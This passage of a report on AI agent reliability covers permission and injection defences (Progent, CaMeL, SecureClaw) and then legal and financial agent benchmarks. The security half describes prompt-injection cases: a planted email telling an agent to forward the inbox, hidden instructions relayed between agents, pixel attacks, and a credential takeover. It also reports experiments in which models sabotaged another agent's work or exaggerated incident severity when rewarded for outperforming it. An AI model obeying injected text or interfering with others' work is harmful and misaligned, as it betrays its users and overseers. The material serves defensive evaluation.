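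The $350,000 limit for the restart tool depends on the $5,000 figure but not on *h*. That figure has to hold for ten restarts together as well as for one, so the limit is wrong if restarting ten services at once brings down the payment system. Engineers can test this in an afternoon, which makes the figure much better to rely on than a rate of 1 in 67,000.

The restart tool leaves engineers 300 more faults to repair than the shell does. The company could reduce that number by adding other narrow tools. If 200 of the 300 faults need only a disk clean-up or a release rolled back, two more capped tools would save another $200,000. The restricted agent would then do better than the shell on average too, provided the new tools' mistakes cost less than $100,000 a year.

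### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (*Progent*, 2025), combines allowlists with limits on parameters and writes new rules for each task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. When the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent then posts the summary.

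Changing the rules is the weak point, because an attacker's text could prompt a change just as Alice's list did. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If they would, someone must approve them. Otherwise, they take effect automatically. In the main test, only 6% of updates needed approval.

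The AgentDojo test has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 attacker goals that researchers hide in the text an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

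In these runs, the software approved every rule change automatically, to imitate a careless user. The formal guarantee against silent expansion therefore gave no protection, and the low figures come from the quality of the rules the language model wrote. The figures are encouraging evidence about those rules, but not about the worst case. When a person reviewed the rules, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero.

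Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. A rule about which tools the agent may use can't prevent this, because the agent has to book a hotel to do its task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with another enforcement system on AgentDojo. In 14 of the successful attacks (78%), the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as updating a scheduled payment. That system also lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

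### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the "code, then execute" pattern. A planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. As the program runs, the software tracks where each value came from and can block an action on that basis, such as emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

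This kind of restriction stops attacks very well, but it used to keep agents from completing most of their tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attack on CaMeL succeeded in the AgentDojo benchmark, but CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL scored 30.0 on the paper's combined measure of security and usefulness, compared with 58.9 for Progent, and processed more than twice as much text.

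Newer models handle a fixed plan better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under one coordinator and tested five models with 949 attacks each. They compared no protection, CaMeL in each agent separately, and their extension, multi-CaMeL, which also protects messages between agents.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no protection | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
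|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5* | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

*Tasks completed are for the 45 tasks left after excluding those that Fable 5 refused on safety grounds.

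Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent committed to a plan, then read something that called for a step the plan didn't contain. An unprotected agent would have added the step. Tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as filing a standard report, should suffer less from this than fault diagnosis, where nearly every step depends on the result of the previous one.

The performance loss for strong models is also less predictable than the table suggests. On a separate test about industrial equipment, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9% with multi-CaMeL, a much larger loss than in the table, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5%, a much smaller one. A firm would have to measure the loss on its own work.

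GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so on this test multi-CaMeL lowered its score by about 21 points without stopping any additional attacks. The protection can still be useful, because the attacks in this test were fixed in advance and real attackers can adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers could adapt, and they got through every leading model evaluated. CaMeL is justified mainly by the protection it offers in the worst case, which a test with fixed attacks mostly doesn't measure because it reflects average performance.

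Protecting each agent separately can still let an attack pass between them. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. CaMeL treated the records as untrusted, and neither the database agent nor the coordinator acted on the instruction. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it included the email in its plan and sent it. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing data separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded against it.

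Even a perfect fixed plan leaves an attacker some influence. If a repair agent's program restarts one service when the log shows a full disk and another when it shows a lost connection, anyone who can write to the log can choose which service restarts. Agents that work by looking at a screen are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to these agents and found that carefully altered pixels could get past even its strongest additional defence.

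SecureClaw, the preview system for emails and payments, lets the agent plan as it works and checks each action when it takes effect. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Ma and Schmid found that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. When attacks were present, however, the protected agent completed 56.6% of its users' tasks, compared with 47.2% for the unprotected agent, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to complete its user's task.

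### A shell contains every other action

An allowlist whose only entry is "run a shell command" permits almost everything. Blocking particular commands doesn't help much, because an agent that is refused the usual command for deleting files can delete them with one line of Python. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the same problem in narrower programs. If the agent may use a program and only the prompt tells it to avoid a destructive option, the agent can still use that option.

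The developer can instead run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to files, network connections and credentials. The agent can then do whatever the sandbox allows, regardless of which commands it uses. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives the example of Codex CLI, which can run without asking for approval because its sandbox limits the damage. Legal agents in LAB can also run scripts, which is safe enough in a closed workspace with copies of eight contracts. A repair agent is harder to sandbox because its job is to change the real system, and it can't do that if the sandbox blocks access to it.

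### Harmless actions can combine into a leak

A legal agent normally reads client files and sends emails, but the two actions combined can disclose a file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can put secrets into a message that looks ordinary. Splitting the two permissions between separate agents doesn't necessarily prevent such leaks. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by several of a company's agents can add up across departments, and recommends looking for such combinations before the agents are deployed.

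Tracking where data came from catches direct copying, but *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak in which the agent copies nothing. A scheduling assistant is allowed to tell outsiders when somebody is free, but not why they are busy at other times. Suppose it offers Tuesday when Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. The person is free on both days, so either offer is acceptable. But an outsider who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the day offered.

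A check that looks at one run at a time cannot detect this leak without false alarms. A well-behaved assistant might also have produced a run that offers Thursday, so a check that never blocks acceptable behaviour has to allow it. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs that are identical except for the reason behind Monday's appointment. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guard systems and found none that makes such comparisons. They also showed the example to nine language models acting as judges, which nearly always approved the individual actions but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

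Other combinations of permitted steps are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs with a live agent, steps that were each permitted together broke the limits of the user's consent. A guard that considered only the user's intention made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combination of steps stopped all 22 violations. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure, which shows that a good model can avoid these leaks but doesn't guarantee that the next model will.

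A simpler way to prevent the calendar leak, which also fits the worst-case argument, is for the calendar tool to return only "free" or "busy". The assistant then never receives information about why someone is busy, so its choices can't reveal it. Restricting what an agent can read is often more reliable than checking what it does with the information.

### Credentials within reach

An agent's effective action set includes everything it can do with any password or access key it can find. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites the case of the Cline project, which used an agent to sort reports of software problems. The agent shared credentials with the system that publishes Cline's software. An attacker took over the agent by prompt injection, which led to an unauthorised release of a tool with millions of users. The agent's job was harmless, and a developer who looked only at its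 intended tools would have greatly underestimated the worst case.

Companies also deliberately give agents accounts with broad permissions, because permissions are tied to roles and change more slowly than assignments, which change by the hour. Kanchi simulated the consequences, without an attacker, using pairs of agents that shared a software release system or a queue of security incidents. Each agent had its own assignment, but its account also allowed it to interfere with the other's work.

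In the release system, three models behaved well as long as interference was not among the suggested actions, although they had the tools for it throughout. When Kanchi listed interference with its payoff and rewarded each agent for doing better than the other, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs, though they mostly cited harm or fairness as their reasons rather than the limits of their assignment.

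Kanchi then added a check that refused any action on the other agent's work. In the incident queue, the other agent had missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With the check, it missed none. Both agents finished their work in all 40 runs, up from 16 and 21. So restrictions don't always reduce the number of completed tasks, and can increase it when several agents share a system.

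An agent could still cause harm in one way, by exaggerating the severity of its own incident and so pushing the other agent out of a shared place in the queue. The check allowed this because setting the severity of its own incident is part of each agent's job. A second defence, in which a language model judged each action, also allowed these false reports, and one of them made the other agent miss its deadline.

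### Text that people rely on

Somebody has to compare a report with the facts to catch exaggeration, and the same is true of everything else an agent writes. The Progent paper excludes attacks on an agent's written output from what its system can prevent, and written output is all that a read-only agent produces.

Suppose the read-only repair agent wrongly reports that a database is an unused copy, and an engineer with administrator rights deletes it. The company loses $20 million, the same as if the agent had deleted the database through the shell, even though the agent's own credential doesn't allow deletion. If engineers follow the agent's advice without checking it, the agent can in effect do whatever their permissions allow, and the worst-case loss is no longer limited to $300,000.

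In legal work, nearly all the risk comes from errors that permission limits can't prevent. The agent that reviews Crestview's contracts only needs permission to read one folder and save a memo, and no permission system would block either action. If the memo leaves out a change-of-control clause, the buyer may spend too much of its $458 million on a company whose best contracts end with the sale.

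## How reliable are agents at contract review and legal research?

Agents do most of a contract review or research assignment correctly, but they usually leave out or misstate something that a lawyer needs. In tests published in 2026, the best agents met every requirement on about 11% of contracting tasks and 43% of research questions.

### The four steps of contract review

A contract reviewer finds the relevant clauses, compares them with the client's policy, rates the risk of each departure from it, and drafts redlines for the other side. An agent can make a different kind of error at each step.

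Suppose a company sells payroll software for $500,000 a year, and a customer sends it a draft contract. Clause 14 caps the seller's liability at one year's fees. Schedule 4, which covers data protection, has a carve-out (an exception) in paragraph 9 that removes this cap for losses from a data breach. Clause 2 makes the schedules prevail wherever they conflict with the main terms.

The seller's playbook allows a cap of one year's fees for most losses and three years' fees, or $1.5 million, for data breaches. It forbids unlimited liability. The customer has 200,000 employees, and a leak of their records would cost about $30 per person, so the seller could owe $6 million.

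| Step | Possible error | Consequence | How a reviewer could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The agent finds clause 14 but misses paragraph 9 | The memo puts the maximum loss at $500,000 | Search the whole contract for references to clause 14 |
| Comparing | The agent checks each clause separately, and the playbook's privacy section doesn't mention caps | The memo reports that both clauses comply | Read the two clauses together |
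| Rating | The agent notices the unlimited liability but rates it "medium" because leaks are rare | The seller may not negotiate the point | Estimate the cost of one leak |
| Redlining | The agent adds a $1.5 million cap to clause 14 | Liability stays unlimited, because Schedule 4 prevails | Apply the edited contract to a leak |

The missed paragraph is the hardest of these errors to notice, because a clause the agent never found doesn't appear in the memo, whereas a bad redline is visible on the page. The correct edit changes paragraph 9 rather than deleting it. Deleting it would leave the customer with the $500,000 cap, which is lower than the seller's policy allows and which the customer would probably reject.

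Later steps rarely correct errors made in earlier ones. If an agent did each of four steps correctly 95% of the time, it would handle only 81% of issues correctly from start to finish.

Agents sometimes make the opposite error at the finding step and report a term that the contract doesn't contain. Harvey has worked on this problem in Review Table, a product that answers the same questions about up to 10,000 documents and puts the answers in a table. With further training, GLM-5.2 learned to leave a question unanswered if it didn't apply to a document, and to cite the exact passage behind an answer. Its answers then scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest rivals, and its citations scored 12.1 points higher. The citation gain may be more useful to a reviewer, because an exact citation makes an answer quick to check.

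Finding relevant information also gets harder as the number of documents grows. On Harvey's very large due diligence tasks, no existing model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

*RCBSF* (2026) divides contract revision among several agents. One sets constraints for a revision, and others draft the new wording and check it. In one case study, the agents repair an unlimited liability clause. Telling a model to reason step by step helped much less than this division of labour, raising its average score on four sets of contract material from 70.4 to 72.8. Dividing the work should help most with redlining, since an agent can't set a constraint for a clause it hasn't found.

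### Scores on contract work

Harvey extended its benchmark to companies' in-house contracting with LAB Contracts, a set of 500 tasks, 50 of which it keeps for testing. According to Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark In-House Contracting*, an agent has to produce whatever moves the negotiation forward, such as a draft, a redline, a list of open issues or a memo referring a decision to someone senior. The experts' rubrics cover both the edits an agent should make and those it should not. As in LAB, language models grade the work, and an agent fails a task if it misses a single edit or red flag.

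The best score Harvey reported on LAB Contracts in August 2026 was Tenet's 11.3%, or about six of the 50 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 24%. Harvey ran all the models itself, since the benchmark had no public leaderboard at the time.

Redline Bench is a contract negotiation benchmark from the data company micro1 and Crosby, a law firm with its own research group on legal agents. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reported its launch in June. An agent negotiates a master services agreement for online software over several turns. At each turn it has to decide "what matters, what to leave alone, how hard to push" and return a marked-up document.

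Attorneys wrote a reference redline for each stage. As micro1 points out, a finished redline may show what an attorney changed but not why, so the designers also turned the attorneys' most important decisions into rubric criteria. Tenet's score of 55.5% measures its agreement with those particular attorneys. Another attorney would probably lose points too, because good lawyers disagree about which clauses are worth contesting. Without a score for another attorney, nobody can tell how many of the points Tenet lost were for errors rather than differences in judgement.

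Ivo, which sells contract review software, compared its product with a human attorney and with Claude for Word, a general assistant. The study used 19 real, anonymised confidentiality agreements, master services agreements and data processing agreements. Three attorneys scored the reviews from 1 to 10 on five criteria without knowing who or what had produced them. Ivo's product averaged 4.52, the human attorney 4.56 and Claude for Word 3.50.

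With only 19 contracts, the 0.04 gap between Ivo's product and the attorney is far too small to be meaningful. The judges also gave the attorney less than half marks, so either the standard was very high or matching this attorney is not much of an achievement. Ivo also concludes that general AI cannot replicate purpose-built legal AI, but a comparison with one general product cannot support such a broad claim.

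LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) is larger, with 3,282 contract reviews covering 21 types of provision. A language model compared LegalOn's reviews blind with those of general models, and LegalOn's product ranked first on all 21 types. The model compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same review both times, which removes a common bias from presentation order. But the better of two reviews can still miss an exception in a schedule, so this kind of ranking doesn't measure reliability.

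All of these results come from companies that sell contract software or contract work, as does the best-known figure about human errors. Spellbook, which also sells contract AI, examined more than 3,000 agreements that 520 organisations had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two decades. Carolino (2026), in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*, reports that Spellbook found drafting issues in 60% of the agreements. Spellbook called 2.5% high-risk, meaning they changed the agreement's meaning in a way that seriously hurt at least one party.

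Spellbook's 60% reflects a low rate of issues, roughly one in every 20 pages, and they were usually minor. The agreements averaged about 20 pages, with 0.85 issues per contract at large companies and 1.31 at others. If issues were spread at random with an average of one per contract, 63% of contracts would have at least one. The 60% also depends on what Spellbook counts as an issue, and the company has an interest in finding many.

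Even so, the figure is a reminder that contracts contain errors after several lawyers have read them. It can't be compared with an agent's 11% on LAB Contracts, because Spellbook counted flaws in finished documents, while the LAB score covers everything a reviewer should have done.

### From the Stanford study to Legal Research Bench

Legal research has a longer record of independent tests. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. According to *Legal Research Bench*, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general models working without a legal database invented authorities far more often. Those products have since changed, so the figures are out of date. But they showed early on that a model connected to a legal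 database can still misread what it finds.

Vals AI built Legal Research Bench to test agents on complete research questions. Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions in eight areas of law, spending about four hours on each. They used new facts to make it harder for a model to answer from memory. Each question has a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric with an average of nine criteria, each worth one, two or three points. At least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion.

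An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every link leads to the authority it names. The agent can read whole pages, search the documents it has saved, and search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. It has three hours per question, though 95% of runs took less than about 50 minutes.

One published question concerns a Virginia trucking company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the trucking company stopped paying the leasing firm. The agent has to decide whether the company was entitled to stop paying and whether the leasing firm is responsible for the defects. The answer depends on Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a business that has accepted goods in a "finance lease" generally has to keep paying.

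Three agents failed this question for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met all 12 criteria, but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points.

The researchers tested 13 models, all released between February and June 2026. These are six of them:

| Model | Fully correct | Rubric points earned | Fully correct without tools | Cost per question |
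|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | $2.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | $1.90 |

Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be luck, since each model answered each question only once. The tools clearly helped, since without them even the best model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. This suggests that these agents rely on finding and reading the law rather than remembering it.

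However, searching more did not help. Opus 4.8 took fewer than 12 turns per question and split its searches about equally between the web and case law, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 turns and made 86 web searches per question. A long list of searches in an agent's log is therefore poor evidence of careful research.

### What the research agents got wrong

Across all 13 models, 27% of answers were fully correct. About 30% missed at least one three-point criterion, so something central was wrong or missing. Another 39% missed only criteria worth one or two points, but many of those criteria required a particular statute or controlling case. The remaining 4% met the whole rubric but failed because of a bad citation.

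Agents had particular trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They answered 20.4% of these correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on them. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for rubric length and the number of sources. Results also varied by subject, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law, where the best model reached only 24.4%. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that does well in one practice area will do well in another.

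The answers were also long. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320, much of it background the question didn't call for. A lawyer checking such an answer has over four times as much to read and may still not notice what is missing.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers. To check its grading, the researchers first had three attorneys grade 341 criteria from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys' rate of agreement with each other was 83.4%. A majority verdict is steadier than one person's and so easier to match, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the model grades better than an attorney. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed criteria slightly more often than it wrongly passed them, so the true scores may be a little higher.

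The researchers did not test other attorneys on the same questions, so there is no human score to compare with 42.9%. The attorneys wrote questions with objectively correct answers, so the test does not cover strategy, negotiation or advice under uncertainty. Developers have also released stronger models since June.

Models score much higher on older tests with short questions. LegalBench has 162 types of small legal reasoning task, and on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page of October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 87.40%, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 86.52%, but on Legal Research Bench GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as Gemini did. Grok 4.3 was only about two points behind GPT-5.5 on LegalBench but 25 points behind on Legal Research Bench, so a buyer who chose a research agent by its LegalBench score could easily pick one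 of the worst.

### The dispute over a Harvey document

In September 2026, Roshi Sharma of the legal practice LawBEAM publicly complained about a document produced by Harvey's product, posting a 15-page transcript on LinkedIn. In the transcript, a user asked Harvey for an authoritative guide to the UK rules on promoting cryptoassets, named the main legislation and asked it to flag uncertain points. Harvey produced 58 pages. A review then identified errors about who may approve promotions, which investors qualify for exemptions, criminal liability and pending court cases.

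*The Harvey episode* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the fullest account, but it is second-hand. It contains an analysis by ChatGPT-5.6 that compared the criticisms with the current handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. According to the analysis, most of the criticisms are correct. For example, crypto businesses that are only registered with the FCA cannot approve other companies' promotions. A rule that Harvey had apparently cited for the compulsory risk warning is about incentives. And if a customer fails the test of whether a product is appropriate for them, the seller can't just give a warning and carry on.

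One AI system's opinion of another's work is weak evidence by itself, but any lawyer can check these points against published rules. The points are also serious, because a business that followed the document could have broken the law.

Sharma has relevant expertise and a commercial interest. Sessionize's speaker profile, *Roshi Sharma*, describes Sharma as chief executive of LawBEAM, a specialised practice for the crypto and blockchain industry. LawBEAM sells the kind of advice that a reliable Harvey guide might replace, which is a reason to check Sharma's criticisms. ChatGPT's comparison with the handbook supports most of them.

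In the conversation, the replies from Harvey's software included an admission of the errors and an explanation that it had put comprehensiveness ahead of accuracy. The company itself doesn't appear to have responded publicly. The software's explanation is a guess, because chatbots often agree with users who criticise them and, according to its own replies, this one couldn't see which model it was running on. The cause could have been the model, the search for sources, an outdated version of a rule or the way the software assembled the document.

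The episode doesn't provide an error rate either. Sharma posted the transcript but not the 58 pages, so outsiders can't count how many statements were right. The document's errors were more dangerous because the user had asked for a "Skill", which an agent consults in later work, so an undetected error could have reappeared in every job that used it.

### Counting invented citations

Court records are the most visible evidence of AI errors in law. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps an international database of decisions in which someone relied on material that an AI had invented, usually a nonexistent case. The Law Gazette puts the number of affected court cases worldwide in the thousands. A UK tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

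Calculating an error rate from these totals would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and the number of errors that courts missed. A count of 100 could come from 10,000 filings with an error rate of 1% if courts caught every error, or from a million filings with an error rate of 0.1% if courts caught one error in ten. A rising count may mean that AI tools have become worse, that more people use them, or that judges and opponents have learned to check.

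The totals also mix different users and products. Some of the mistakes were made by litigants who had no lawyer and used a free chatbot, and these are weak evidence of how an agent connected to a legal database would perform. The counts also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but they may not notice that an agent has misread a real one.

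Still, individual cases can show how a specialised product fails in practice. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that seven invented cases had appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer responsible had used a legal AI platform that she wrongly believed was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. She might have been more suspicious of a general chatbot. A buyer can prevent this mistake by finding out which databases a product searches and whether it checks each citation before showing it.

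### What lawyers must do

Courts hold the lawyer responsible for a filing, whichever tool produced it. In the English case of Ayinde, the senior judge Dame Victoria Sharp required an "appropriate degree of oversight" when lawyers use AI, as Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* reports. In a 2026 tax case, Elden, the tribunal imposed extra verification requirements after receiving inaccurate case summaries that AI had clearly prepared. New Zealand's Supreme Court has warned that citing unverified AI output risks contempt of court, according to LawFuel's *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* (2026).

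Firms also cannot excuse errors by saying they delegated the work. Gatehouse Law's *AI hallucinations and professional liability* describes an immigration case in which a firm's court papers cited several inaccurate authorities. A judge ordered the firm to identify who had written the papers, and it was a part-time trainee. The supervising solicitor blamed poor supervision and outdated templates. The firm still had to explain why the tribunal should not refer it to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

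Large firms face the same problem. Pinsent Masons reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in May 2026 after a junior lawyer used AI that made up law in letters to a court (Beaver, 2026, *Pinsent Masons Self-Reports To SRA Over Lawyer's Use Of AI*). The judge decided not to consider contempt proceedings. In October, the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, repeated that solicitors remain accountable when they use AI (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*).

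Penalties vary widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a US federal judge removed a California attorney from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after he relied on fictitious citations and inaccurate accounts of cases in three filings. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a foreign lawyer registered in England lost the right to practise after using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.

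The American Bar Association (ABA) said in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They must also protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use the tools, correct false statements to a court and charge only reasonable fees. In some situations they must tell the client that they are using AI.

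The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's model. Brinsa notes that California's State Bar similarly expects lawyers to understand their systems' limits and verify the output themselves. Gellis and Masnick, in *legal ethics*, add that some tools store and reuse the data they receive, so a lawyer could breach confidentiality even when every answer is correct.

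The ABA's standard requires more than looking up each citation. In Legal Research Bench, a bad citation was the only fault in about 6% of the failed answers. Most of the others lacked a rule, an authority or a conclusion that the question needed. Confirming that every cited case exists will catch the errors that lead to sanctions, but a lawyer has to do some independent research to find a controlling case the agent omitted.

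## How reliable are agents at financial analysis, trade surveillance and regulatory reporting?

Agents copy financial figures accurately but often choose the wrong figure for the question. In October 2026 the best agent earned 65% of the available credit on a test of junior analysts' work. Language models that looked for market abuse in simulated trades did no better overall than a few hand-written rules. No firm or regulator appears to have published an error rate for agents that report transactions.

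An agent that analyses filings or monitors trades produces only text, but it can still do harm if an investor buys shares because of a wrong figure or a compliance officer closes a case because of a wrong verdict. A wrong transaction report, by contrast, breaks the rules as soon as the firm files it. An agent that places orders moves money directly, so a firm can cap much of the damage in advance.

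### Analysing company filings

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests models on 450 private questions about public companies. Each model gets two hours per question and six tools, including a calculator, share price history and a search of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) database of company filings. Three language models grade the answers against weighted checks. An answer scores zero if it fails any "dealbreaker", a check for a fact or number that an acceptable answer must contain.

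On October 29 Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4%. The best rate of answers passing every check was a little over half (Vals AI gives both 50.88% and 55.79%). The best scores varied widely by type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| General quantitative | Compare how long two retailers hold their inventory | 81.8% |
| Disclosure analysis | Find a detail in the notes to the accounts | 74.5% |
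| Comparables | Rank large US banks by capital above the legal minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Work out the price of past takeovers relative to earnings | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Value a company from its projected cash flows | 34.5% |

Agents score lower the more an answer depends on conventions that the question doesn't spell out. One published question asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, and for most of Centene's business the minimum is 85%. The model divided medical costs by premium revenue, got 86.2% for 2020 and concluded that Centene was above the minimum. Dividing by combined premium and service revenue, a figure in the same accounts, would have given 83.1% and the opposite conclusion.

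That answer passed every check, although it also reported that Centene had set aside $238 million in 2020 for rebates on individual plans. The law applies the minimum plan by plan, so "no rebate" is correct only for the company as a whole. A question written to have one correct answer can still depend on an unstated choice, such as whether to assess each plan or the whole company.

Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the first version, 48.3%. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on a later version in June 2026 but 51.5% on the harder version described here, which Vals AI has since replaced.

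Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently a finance version of Ling 3.0 Flash, scored 54.9%, while the general version scored 30.3%. All models used the same harness, so finance training probably explains most of the difference, which is much larger than the gains from training in law. But 25 models without a finance label scored higher than Ling 3.0 Flash Fin. One of them, MiMo V2.6 Flash, scored 56.3% and cost $0.07 per question, compared with $0.04 for the finance model.

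### Accurate figures with the wrong meaning

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by the earliest cause of the error. In 76% of cases the agent relied on missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and in 17% it used a wrong definition or method. Only two answers, about 1%, contained an arithmetic or sign error. These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its labels.

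Their examples show how each kind of error arises:

- **Extraction.** An agent looked up the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the US had fallen by 8.9%. It had risen by 65.6%.
- **Calculation.** An agent correctly worked out that −27 + 21 = −6 for the change in a bank's pension expense, then reported an increase of $6 million.
- **Choice of rule.** An agent divided the revenue of a Caterpillar division by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. The right denominator, revenue from reportable segments, gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both figures.

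A better calculator would prevent almost none of these errors. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by testing three agents on 540 questions about company filings and checking each number twice, once for its digits and arithmetic and once for its meaning. One question asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing gives as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

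Overall, between 95% and 99% of each agent's scored numbers passed the check on digits and arithmetic. On Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings, only 65% to 83% passed the check on meaning. On totals for groups like Point72, fewer than half passed that check. The test covers only nine such groups. The agents could also retrieve only a limited number of passages, so some errors occurred because they never saw the evidence they needed. A financial analyst reviewed a sample and found that the automatic scoring was, if anything, too generous on the group totals.

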